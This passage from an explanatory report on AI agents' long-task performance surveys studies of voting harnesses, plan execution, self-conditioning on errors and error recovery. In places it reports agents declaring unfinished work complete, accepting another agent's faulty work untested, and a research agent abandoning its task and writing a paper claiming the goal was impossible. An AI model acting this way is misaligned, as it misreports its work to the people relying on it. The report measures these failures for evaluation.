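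| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and MAKER solved the puzzle without error. The answers weren't completely independent, since the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. On a few moves the model kept making mistakes for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or very long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

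Voting had done little for Gemma3-12B in the running sum, probably because all of its samples in a turn relied on the same record, including any earlier mistakes, so they could easily be wrong together. GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, saw only the current position and was already right 999 times in 1,000, which is when voting works best.

With a single call per move at that error rate, the model would have a 50% horizon of about 693 moves. MAKER completed more than a thousand times as many moves with the same model, using a plan that Meyerson and colleagues had supplied. A very long successful run is therefore not by itself evidence of good planning, and an evaluator who compared MAKER with a plain loop could mistake a change in the harness for a better model.

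This approach needs a task that can be divided into small steps in advance and answers that the harness can compare. In the Tower of Hanoi, the method determines one right move at each point. Two good fixes for the invoice bug would rarely match character for character, so they would count as different answers in a simple vote. Giving each call more steps doesn't avoid the problem, because long sequences seldom match and the expected cost rises exponentially with their length.

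Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insights, their term for the ideas and strategies for solving a problem, and say MAKER tests only execution. They have also tried having the model divide up the problem, and early results on multiplying large numbers were promising. It is still unclear whether most important problems can be divided this way. In much real work, finding the right division is a large part of the planning.

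### When agents write their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) studied agents in conditions closer to their ordinary work. The agents wrote their own plans, so a failure could still come from a bad plan. The tasks included fixing the coding faults in SWE-bench Verified and doing the simulated household chores of ALFWorld, where an agent types commands to, for example, find a tomato, heat it and put it in the bin.

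In one condition, the agent wrote a plan and then worked in a plain loop with the plan in its context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out all the steps of its plan in order in only 27% of its ALFWorld runs and 25% of its SWE-bench runs. On ALFWorld, the share fell from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are rough because the program that matched the agent's actions to the plan had only limited agreement with two human labellers (κ = 0.31 and 0.34), who agreed with each other hardly any better (κ = 0.35). An agent may also have good reason to abandon a plan, for instance if it finds no tomato in the fridge.

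Oota and colleagues then built four executors, programs that make the agent work in the way a particular kind of plan requires:

- The predefined executor carries out a fixed list of steps.
- The sequential executor lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- The search executor has the agent write up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge choose the best run.

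The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan in context, plain loop | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined executor | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential executor | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search executor | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Executor for the kind of plan the model chose | 0.72 | 0.42 |

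With a plan in the plain loop, the agent's success rate was 0.48 on ALFWorld and 0.36 on SWE-bench. The best executor raised the first to 0.92 but the second only to 0.44. Oota and colleagues attribute these gains to plan execution. That is doubtful for ALFWorld, because the search executor tries about three different plans and keeps one, which changes the planning and doesn't make the agent follow any one plan more faithfully. Extra attempts alone explain little of the ALFWorld gain, since success reached only 0.53 when they ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose between the runs.

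The predefined executor comes closest to testing faithful execution, because it only carries out a list that the agent wrote at the start. It raised success by 8 percentage points on ALFWorld and by about 1 on SWE-bench. But it also stops the agent from adapting its plan, which may hide some of the benefit of following the plan.

The gains probably differ mainly because the two benchmarks are difficult for different reasons. An ALFWorld chore takes an expert about four to nine actions, and much of the uncertainty is about where things are. One plan can send the agent to the fridge for the tomato and another to the countertop, so three plans cover the likely places. In SWE-bench, a step such as "repair the function" contains most of the difficulty, and rearranging the steps doesn't remove it. When Oota and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the four executors solved it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash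 reached 95% on ALFWorld but only 55% on SWE-bench.

The limit on actions in the environment also mattered. Both benchmarks allowed 24, which is plenty for a household task such as heating a tomato but tight for finding and repairing a fault in a large program. With the hierarchical executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed about 10 of 13 planned steps per task on ALFWorld. In the SWE-bench runs for which Oota and colleagues report completion, it finished about 2 of 14. A higher limit might therefore have produced a larger gain. Yet the hierarchical executor had the best score on SWE-bench, so the agent often fixed the fault without finishing its plan.

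Choosing between finished attempts was also harder on SWE-bench, where the judge had no access to the hidden tests that decide whether a repair works. At least one of three runs without a plan succeeded on 51% of the SWE-bench tasks, but the run the judge chose succeeded on only 41%. On ALFWorld, the figures were 60% and 53%. The search executor uses the same judge, which may partly explain why it did no better than the sequential executor on SWE-bench.

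Grading the plans would not have predicted these results. Another model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how the runs went. The plans DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for the plain loop averaged 2.84 and those it wrote for the search executor averaged 2.53, although the search executor completed almost twice as many tasks. Within each arrangement, the correlation between a plan's score and the run's success never exceeded 0.19. To find out whether a newer agent plans better, an evaluator therefore needs to test whether its plans work, because a high score from a model that only reads them is weak evidence.

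## Editing the record to test whether errors breed errors

An evaluator can test for self-conditioning by changing the mistakes in a model's record while keeping the task and the record's length the same. If accuracy on the next step changes, the mistakes must have caused the change.

Sinha and colleagues edited the record in their running-sum task to find out whether accuracy per turn had fallen because the record was getting longer or because it contained more errors. They wrote the earlier turns themselves, keeping the answer format but making a chosen share of the totals wrong, then measured how often the model got turn 100 right.

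A healed history contains no wrong totals, so any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. If accuracy falls further when a record of the same length contains errors, that additional loss is self-conditioning. Suppose a model gets turn 1 right 98% of the time and turn 100 right 90% of the time after a healed history, but only 60% when half of the earlier totals are wrong. Length then reduces accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the errors reduce it by another 30.

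Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Larger models coped better with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a healed history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals rose, and self-conditioning grew with model size. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples in their context, including patterns of wrong answers.

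Models may respond differently to planted errors than to their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were trained to correct artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning, the skill transferred poorly to their own mistakes. Self-conditioning could therefore be stronger or weaker in ordinary runs than in the running-sum experiment.

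### Why reasoning models resisted the errors

Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context.
- The harness deleted the model's old reasoning from the record after each turn and kept only the answers, so the model may have worked out each turn more independently.

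The experiment can't separate these reasons because the reasoning models always ran with their old reasoning deleted. Sinha and colleagues also tested Gemma3 models that they had prompted to reason step by step, but these differed from the Qwen3 models in their training as well:

| Model | Old reasoning deleted | Old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 in reasoning mode | No self-conditioning | Not tested |
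| Gemma3 prompted to reason | Stops reasoning after a few turns | Self-conditioning |

The missing test is to run the Qwen3 models with their earlier reasoning, including any errors, still in the record. This is harder to set up than changing a total. If the evaluator plants a wrong answer after correct reasoning, the model may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the error itself. If the evaluator plants the error inside the reasoning, they have to choose whether to put it in the lookup or in the addition. A hundred turns of reasoning would also fill most context windows.

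The answer matters for explaining a longer horizon. If the protection comes from training, it should carry over to any harness, but if it comes from deleting old reasoning, an evaluator could remove it by switching to a harness that keeps the reasoning.

A little evidence suggests that training matters. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent trained by imitation that repeated one failed command for more than 30 steps during an ALFWorld chore. Another agent, trained to evaluate actions, worked out why its command had failed and corrected it. However, the comparison is between two selected runs of different chores.

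Reasoning models may also be less resistant to their own earlier errors on tasks other than the running sum. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations with three open reasoning models and one leading model, and found that mistakes and invented facts in a model's earlier replies could spread to later ones. Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and saw that it didn't refer back to earlier totals. An agent fixing the invoice bug can't ignore its earlier work, because its next edit has to fit the previous ones.

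### Shorter records and self-checking

Sinha and colleagues tried two ways to reduce self-conditioning. One was to show Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. Its accuracy improved as they shortened the record, so it could continue longer. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But if an agent working on the invoice bug saw only its last few actions, it might forget that it had already ruled out the template and investigate it again.

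The other was to tell the model to check its previous total before each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the context filled up and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Self-checking is a long calculation, so it gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

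### How often real agents seem to do it

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from AgentErrorBench, a public collection with notes on why each run failed, and looked for ones where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled self-conditioning.

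These shares are probably closer to upper limits than to measurements. The matching notes included overlong plans caused by earlier errors, misjudged progress and failures blamed on the wrong cause, which another labeller might count as poor planning or poor recovery. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The failed searches in its record may have led it to make similar ones, or it may have had no better idea. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by deleting the failed searches and checking whether the agent then tried something different, but Sinha and colleagues didn't edit any of these records.

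### Small agents that repeat a failed call

Harnesses normally leave a failed action in the record together with its error message, on the assumption that this will discourage the agent from trying it again. In August 2026, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that assumption on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. The test stops at a point where a particular call will fail, for example because it lacks a required argument. It then compares the model's probability of writing that call before and after the failed attempt enters the record:

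G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, error)

Here C is the record before the attempt, a is the failing call, and π is the model's probability of writing that call. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4, so the failed call became more likely. The average is about −1.03 per token, which multiplies each token's odds by 2.8. In a choice between four candidate calls, the failed call's probability rose from 6% to 54%.

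When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call, 83% of the effect remained. Most of the effect therefore came from having the text of the call in the record, not from the models misreading the error message. More detailed messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference to the probability of a repeat. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar tendency in coding problems, where models often repeated a sample solution from their context even though other answers were possible.

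This kind of copying can't explain the general rise in errors in the running sum, because the wrong totals there changed from turn to turn. An agent could have both problems, making more errors in general and also tending to repeat one particular failed action.

Gumaan then let a 0.5-billion-parameter model work freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its most likely next token:

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
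|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failures | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the exact call | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition because it returned the model to exactly the situation in which it had chosen the bad call. The model would probably repeat itself less if its tokens were chosen with some randomness. Blocking failed calls nearly eliminated repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks, because it often couldn't find a call that worked.

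Within each model family, the larger models were less prone to repetition. A line fitted to all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Since self-conditioning in the running sum grew with size, we can't assume that frontier agents are either immune to this problem or badly affected by it.

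A recorded error may even be useful if the record also shows how the agent fixed it. Duan and colleagues found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

### Damage in the files

An agent's mistake stays in its transcript and may also damage the workspace, for example by breaking code or misconfiguring a machine. That damage can make later steps fail even if the model never sees its earlier actions. Correcting the errors in a real agent's transcript therefore requires repairing the files too, or the transcript will describe work that the files don't contain.

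In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured the effect of a damaged workspace without the transcript. They collected 198 workspaces in which an agent had declared a task finished although it still failed hidden tests. The tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. A second agent then received the original request and the unfinished workspace, with no transcript and no warning that anything was wrong. The same agent also attempted each task from a clean start. The table shows the results on DeepSWE:

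| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that left exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

Inheriting the work reduced agents' success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. Yet the median DeepSWE workspace already passed 98.4% of its tests, so there was often little left to fix. The agents could usually do the remaining work, since they passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the inherited work failed when they started clean.

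Li and colleagues attribute the drop to acceptance bias, their term for agents letting the existing work define what remains to be done instead of checking it against the request. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked through the inherited changes, ran the visible tests, which passed, and submitted the work without editing a file. When it started from scratch, it had passed all 11 of the missing hidden tests. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started again, although all could have. GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three of the other agents did so in at most 2 of 30.

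These drops can't come from a transcript of past errors, because the agents didn't have one. But the workspace and the transcript aren't completely separate, because when an agent opens a faulty file, the faulty code enters its context and may influence what it writes next. The experiment also makes agents more likely to accept the faulty work, since the work came from another agent and looked finished, whereas an agent partway through its own run may know that its tests are failing.

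An evaluator could measure the transcript's own effect by keeping the damaged workspace fixed and varying how much of the failed attempt the agent sees. An earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, comes close to this. Li and colleagues cite its finding that more context from a failed attempt can make recovery less likely.

### The claim of a sevenfold rise in errors

The most precise published estimate of the harm done by a failed attempt comes from May 2026. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, claims that an agent's error rate per step rises 7.1-fold when it retries a task with the failed attempt still in its context. In Yang's model, an attempt has T steps and succeeds only if every step does. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each retry with a lower probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

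p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

The data are two figures that the company Verdent published about its own coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt on every issue had a 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. In Yang's model, the shortfall arises because retries succeed only 11.3% of the time. If each attempt takes eight steps, the error rate per step would be 3.4% in a first attempt and 23.9% in a retry, or 7.1 times as high.

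Yang reports that the model fits the data to within 0.001, but this doesn't test the model, because p₀ is taken directly from the one-attempt figure and p₁ is chosen to match the three-attempt figure. The assumption of eight steps has a limited effect on the ratio, which would be 3.7 with a single step and never exceeds 8 with any number of steps. It is also unclear whether the model applies to these data, because the description Yang quotes refers to "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which doesn't establish that the failed transcript stayed in the agent's context.

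A mix of easy and hard issues explains the figures just as well. Suppose the agent always solves 73.05% of the issues and has an 11.3% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, regardless of earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three, as Verdent reported. Most retries would fail because only hard issues would reach a second attempt.

Yang's own comparison data show how large this effect can be. An agent called USEagent solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If every issue were equally difficult, we would expect it to solve 86.7% within five. Yang attributes the gap to differences in difficulty, because nothing carried over between attempts. Yet putting these figures into the retry model with eight steps gives a 2.2-fold rise in errors, even though contamination was impossible.

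Yang also concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps, which follows from the model's assumption that a failed attempt raises the error rate. Gumaan's deterministic agent repeated itself more when the harness deleted its failures, and clearing the context would not repair a damaged workspace. To test the 7.1-fold claim, an evaluator would take issues the agent had just failed to resolve, restore the original files, and randomly keep or delete the failed transcript before the next attempt.

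### Could less self-conditioning explain the growth since 2025?

Weaker self-conditioning could have lengthened horizons, but it probably can't explain most of the growth since early 2025. An agent prone to self-conditioning still succeeds if its plan is workable and it makes no errors, because then there is nothing in its record to condition on. In the illustrative formula with per-step error rate e and recovery rate r, self-conditioning can therefore do no worse than turn every error into a fatal one. That would raise the fatal-error rate from e(1 − r) to e. Eliminating it can lengthen the horizon by at most a factor of about

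1 / (1 − r)

If an agent repairs half of its errors when its record doesn't influence it, weaker self-conditioning can account for at most a doubling. It could account for all of the sixteenfold growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if the older agent could have repaired about 94% of its errors without that influence. That is well above the recovery rates that Duan and colleagues measured, though self-conditioning may have lowered those rates. Weaker self-conditioning and better recovery together could explain more of the growth than either would alone.

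The timing also suggests that reducing self-conditioning played a smaller role after 2024. If reasoning models do resist errors in their record, much of the benefit would have come when developers first adopted them. METR's failure labels fit this, since repeated failed actions became much rarer between GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, although the change of harness may account for part of that. By 2025, most leading agents used reasoning models, so there may have been less self-conditioning left to remove.

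The literature lacks an error-injection experiment that compares an older model with its successor on long agent tasks. The evaluator would stop each run once an error has been repaired, then continue it many times from the original record and many times from a healed record of the same length, with the error edited out. The files would be identical in both conditions. If the healed record helps the older model much more than the newer one, self-conditioning has weakened. Repeating the test, once with earlier reasoning kept in the record and once with it deleted, would show whether the improvement came from the model or the harness.

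## Counting errors and recoveries separately

To find out whether a newer agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them, an evaluator has to mark three points for each error in the transcripts. Onset is the step where the error occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or starts to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the screen, the files or a tool's response shows that the error is gone.

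Duan and colleagues describe an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It notices the problem at step 5, two steps after the first error, and gets back to Delta's site at step 8, three steps later.

Success rates don't show whether an agent made errors or recovered from them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 command-line runs by seven models and found that 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. An agent can also pass a task's tests without repairing an error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents from saved states that already contained an error. In AppWorld, where agents work with simulated personal apps, 84 restarted runs passed the task's tests, but 40 of them left the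 error, in some cases a duplicate payment, in place.

### Deciding when an error begins and ends

Evaluators can easily count too many recoveries. The annotation rules in *ReTerm* (2026), which trains command-line agents on their own failures, allow the label "recovered" only if the transcript shows the error, the correction and later evidence that the correction worked. An attempted fix, the agent's claim to have fixed the problem, or success on the whole task is not enough. Evaluators should also check the state at the end of the run, because agents sometimes undo their corrections. In one of Dokme and colleagues' test environments, agents with a repair plan later undid about one in six of theirs.

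The onset of an error can be hard to find because many errors produce no message. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and its first visible sign at about step 16. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs of long desktop tasks. The median error became visible 17 steps after its onset, and 60% of the errors that became visible did so only at the final step. An evaluator who dates errors from the first error message will therefore place many onsets too late and make recovery look faster than it was.

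Zhao and colleagues also mark a lock-in point, after which they saw no correct recovery. The median lock-in was at step 12, before the typical first sign of trouble. They identify this point in hindsight, so it shows where the agent stopped making progress towards a repair, though a repair may still have been possible later.

### ReInBench

Duan and colleagues studied 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in their dataset ReInBench (October 2026). The agents repaired 52% of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and GPT-5 did tasks on websites. Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers each checked every annotation against the transcript. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole run again and settled the labels by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels,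 so they may have missed errors that both models overlooked. Those errors are probably often silent ones that the agent never repaired, in which case the true recovery rate is lower than 52%.

When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, although the slowest took 78. Agents typically recognised the error after about one step. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators couldn't identify any moment when the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product. These times cover only errors that the agents repaired, so they don't show how long other errors went unnoticed.

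After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Of the same-type repairs, 79.4% took no more steps than the first repair, compared with 52.5% of the different-type repairs. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from the first repair.

However, the difference in recovery rates could arise without any learning, because some types of error are easier to repair. Suppose two types are equally common, and agents repair 91% of one and 32% of the other, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The first error an agent repairs will usually be the easy type, so a later error of the same type will usually be easy too. Agents would then repair 76% of later errors of the same type and 47% of those of a different type, almost the same rates as in ReInBench. To test for learning, an evaluator could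 restart the agent just before the second error, with and without the first repair in its record.

### How much came from fewer errors, and how much from recovery

ReInBench includes an older and a newer Claude model on the same set of desktop tasks, so we can separate the two kinds of improvement:

| Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
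|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |

The number of unrepaired errors per run is the number of errors per run multiplied by the share that the agent doesn't repair. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, errors per run fell by a factor of 1.91 and the unrepaired share by a factor of 1.60. Together these make a factor of 3.05:

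1.91 × 1.60 ≈ 3.05

Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms. Fewer errors account for ln 1.91 / ln 3.05, or 58%, of the improvement, and better recovery accounts for the other 42%. A comparison of success rates would not have revealed this split. Kimi K2.5 repairs a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it makes fewer errors, so it has slightly fewer unrepaired ones.

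This split is only approximate, because it depends on the number of errors per run, not per step. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs were about twice as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, the two models would make errors equally often per step. Duan and colleagues also excluded 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 360 runs, and 21 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, after checking the annotations for completeness and consistency. If those 56 runs contained no errors, the split would be about even. The improvement in recovery is more robust. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%.

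ReInBench counts two errors when an agent repairs an error and then makes it again, but counts a string of failed attempts at one repair as a single error. An agent that keeps repairing and repeating an error can therefore have both a higher error count and a higher recovery rate than one that never repairs it.

Agents can complete a task despite an unrepaired error, so a threefold fall in unrepaired errors doesn't necessarily mean a threefold longer horizon. Agents completed 20.6% of the tasks on which they repaired none of their errors, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 60.0% of those on which they repaired all. Duan and colleagues also count misread instructions and unsupported assumptions as errors, so some of the errors that disappeared were probably planning errors, and the 58% shouldn't be read as a measure of better execution.

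### Why other tests find much less recovery

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that computer-use agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Dokme and colleagues tested twelve models without help. On average, the models corrected 2% of errors, and the best, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21%. Hu and colleagues had six agents resume their own failed runs from points after the decisive error. At best, an agent noticed 44.0% of the errors and completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

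These results are compatible with ReInBench's 52% because the studies use different errors. ReInBench includes misclicks that are obvious on the next screenshot. Hu and colleagues start from errors that had already made a run fail. Dokme and colleagues start from errors with lasting effects, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. Their agents also usually continue from another model's history, and 15 of their 129 errors are impossible to fix.

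An agent therefore has no single recovery rate, and comparing rates from ordinary runs can be misleading. Suppose an older agent makes 80 easy errors and repairs 75% of them, and makes 20 hard errors and repairs 10% of them. Its overall recovery rate is 62%. A newer agent makes only 20 easy errors and repairs 80% of them, and makes 20 hard errors and repairs 20% of them. The newer agent is better at repairing both kinds, but its overall rate is only 50%. Restarting both agents from the same errors avoids this problem, but doesn't show how often each agent makes those errors.

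### How training produces recovery

The first attempts to get language models to correct themselves relied on prompts. The model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, with no change to its weights. Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) showed that this can fail when the model has no reliable feedback. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to find and correct errors.

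Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide the most direct evidence that multi-turn reinforcement learning can improve recovery without improving ordinary steps. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for completing whole tasks. They then put the original and trained models in identical situations, sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the actions' average quality. In FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the value of every move exactly. In a programming task, they scored each version of the code by the share of tests it passed.

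| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, just after a planted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model's success after a planted error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's success after a planted error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model was no better at the average step, but it was clearly better after an error. This helped only when it had enough turns. At the full turn limit, it solved 72.4% of the FrozenLake puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the original. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7%, slightly fewer than the original's 30.3%. An evaluator who saw only the results at the full limit might assume the trained model made fewer errors per step.

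These models are small and their tasks last at most 70 turns, so the same may not be true of frontier agents. In ReInBench, the newer Claude model improved in both ways, although we don't know how much of either improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Agents can also learn recovery from examples. Hu and colleagues took failed runs, had a model continue them with hints about the error, and kept the continuations that completed the task. They removed the hints and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate 8,577 of these recoveries. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

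| | Before training | Trained on successes | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed in its own failed runs | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Tasks completed from a clean start | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

The last row counts tasks that the model completed in at least one of three attempts. The control suggests that most of the gain came from learning to recover, not just from more practice in the same environment. This supports the idea that better recovery can produce longer successful runs. But the model still rarely completed a task when it took over after an error. Even immediately after its own mistake, its success rate rose only from 1.2% to 4.7%. Some of the gain on runs that started without an error may therefore come from avoiding errors by checking its work more carefully.

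*PivotOPD* (2026) trains agents both to avoid mistakes and to recover from them. In more than half of the failed runs it examined, the agent made a pivotal mistake, usually early, that took it further from completing the task. A teacher model shows the agent what it should have done at that point and how to recover over the next few turns. Correcting the mistake and guiding the later turns were both effective ways to restore success, so a longer horizon after this training wouldn't show which skill had improved.

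### Agents that stick with a failing approach

METR's failure labels show that agents became much less likely to repeat a failed action, but an agent can vary its actions and still stick with an approach that doesn't work. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a file-search tool that had worked earlier stopped returning files. Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling it with slightly different search terms instead of looking for another tool. *Hell or High Water* (2025) reports that when a function became unavailable, agents using open and commercial models often failed to find another route to the goal, although one always existed.

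The record of failed attempts may itself discourage an agent from switching strategies. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave a Qwen model different invented histories of earlier searches. The model always switched strategies with no history, 87% of the time after a history of neutral searches, and 23.5% of the time after a history of dead ends. A longer context alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. The model may have treated the earlier work as an investment, or it may have continued the pattern in its record, as in self-conditioning.

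Switching approaches more often isn't necessarily better. *TraceML* (2026) compared people and agents developing machine-learning models, and counted an edit as a pivot if it changed something basic, such as the objective or how the data was represented. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and another agent, MLEvolve, in 58%. In the three steps after a pivot, people's results improved more often than they got worse, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. The agents could recover a lost score by further tuning, but almost never returned to an approach they had abandoned.

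Agents can also notice an error and still fail to recover from it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed runs had a response before lock-in. In 24% of failed runs, the agent knew something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, and spent most of its steps after lock-in repairing the wrong problem.

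### Whether recovery counts as planning

Some recoveries only require the agent to carry out the same plan again. In the Delta example, the agent typed the departure airport in the wrong place and went back to enter it properly. The plan didn't have to change, so this is a repair of execution.

Other recoveries require a new plan. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to build a detector as part of a research project. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. It had the tools to start again with a different approach, including the ability to launch helper agents that knew nothing of the failed work. The agent reran experiments and added checks, so it could repair individual steps, but it never replaced the plan. The requirement to produce a paper may have encouraged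 it to keep the original plan.

Dokme and colleagues' experiment helps to show which part of recovery is difficult. They restarted each agent from the same errors with increasing amounts of help:

| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: errors corrected | All twelve models: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 2% |
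| A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | 43% | 11% |

Most of the improvement came when agents received a diagnosis and a repair plan as well as notice of the error, which suggests that working out what to do was a larger obstacle than noticing the error. Even with a plan, agents corrected only 70 of 228 errors in tool-use tasks where Dokme and colleagues had already shown that a fix existed, so carrying out the repair was also difficult, at least for these mostly open-weight models.

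In the Claude comparison, the 42% would all belong to execution if every additional recovery repeated a step of an unchanged plan, and all to planning if every one required a new approach. ReInBench doesn't report this distinction, but an evaluator could draw it by comparing the steps the agent intended to take before the error with those it took after the repair. If the remaining steps are the same, the agent repaired its execution, and if it chose different ones because the old plan no longer worked, it replanned. In the invoice example, retyping a botched edit to the currency conversion would be a repair of execution, while giving up on the invoice template and tracing the wrong total back to its source would be replanning.

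## Testing whether the plans themselves have improved

Some recoveries are really changes of plan, so better planning may already account for part of the improvement in recovery. Direct evidence that a newer agent plans better could take several forms:

- A third model completes more tasks when it follows the newer agent's plans than when it follows the older agent's.
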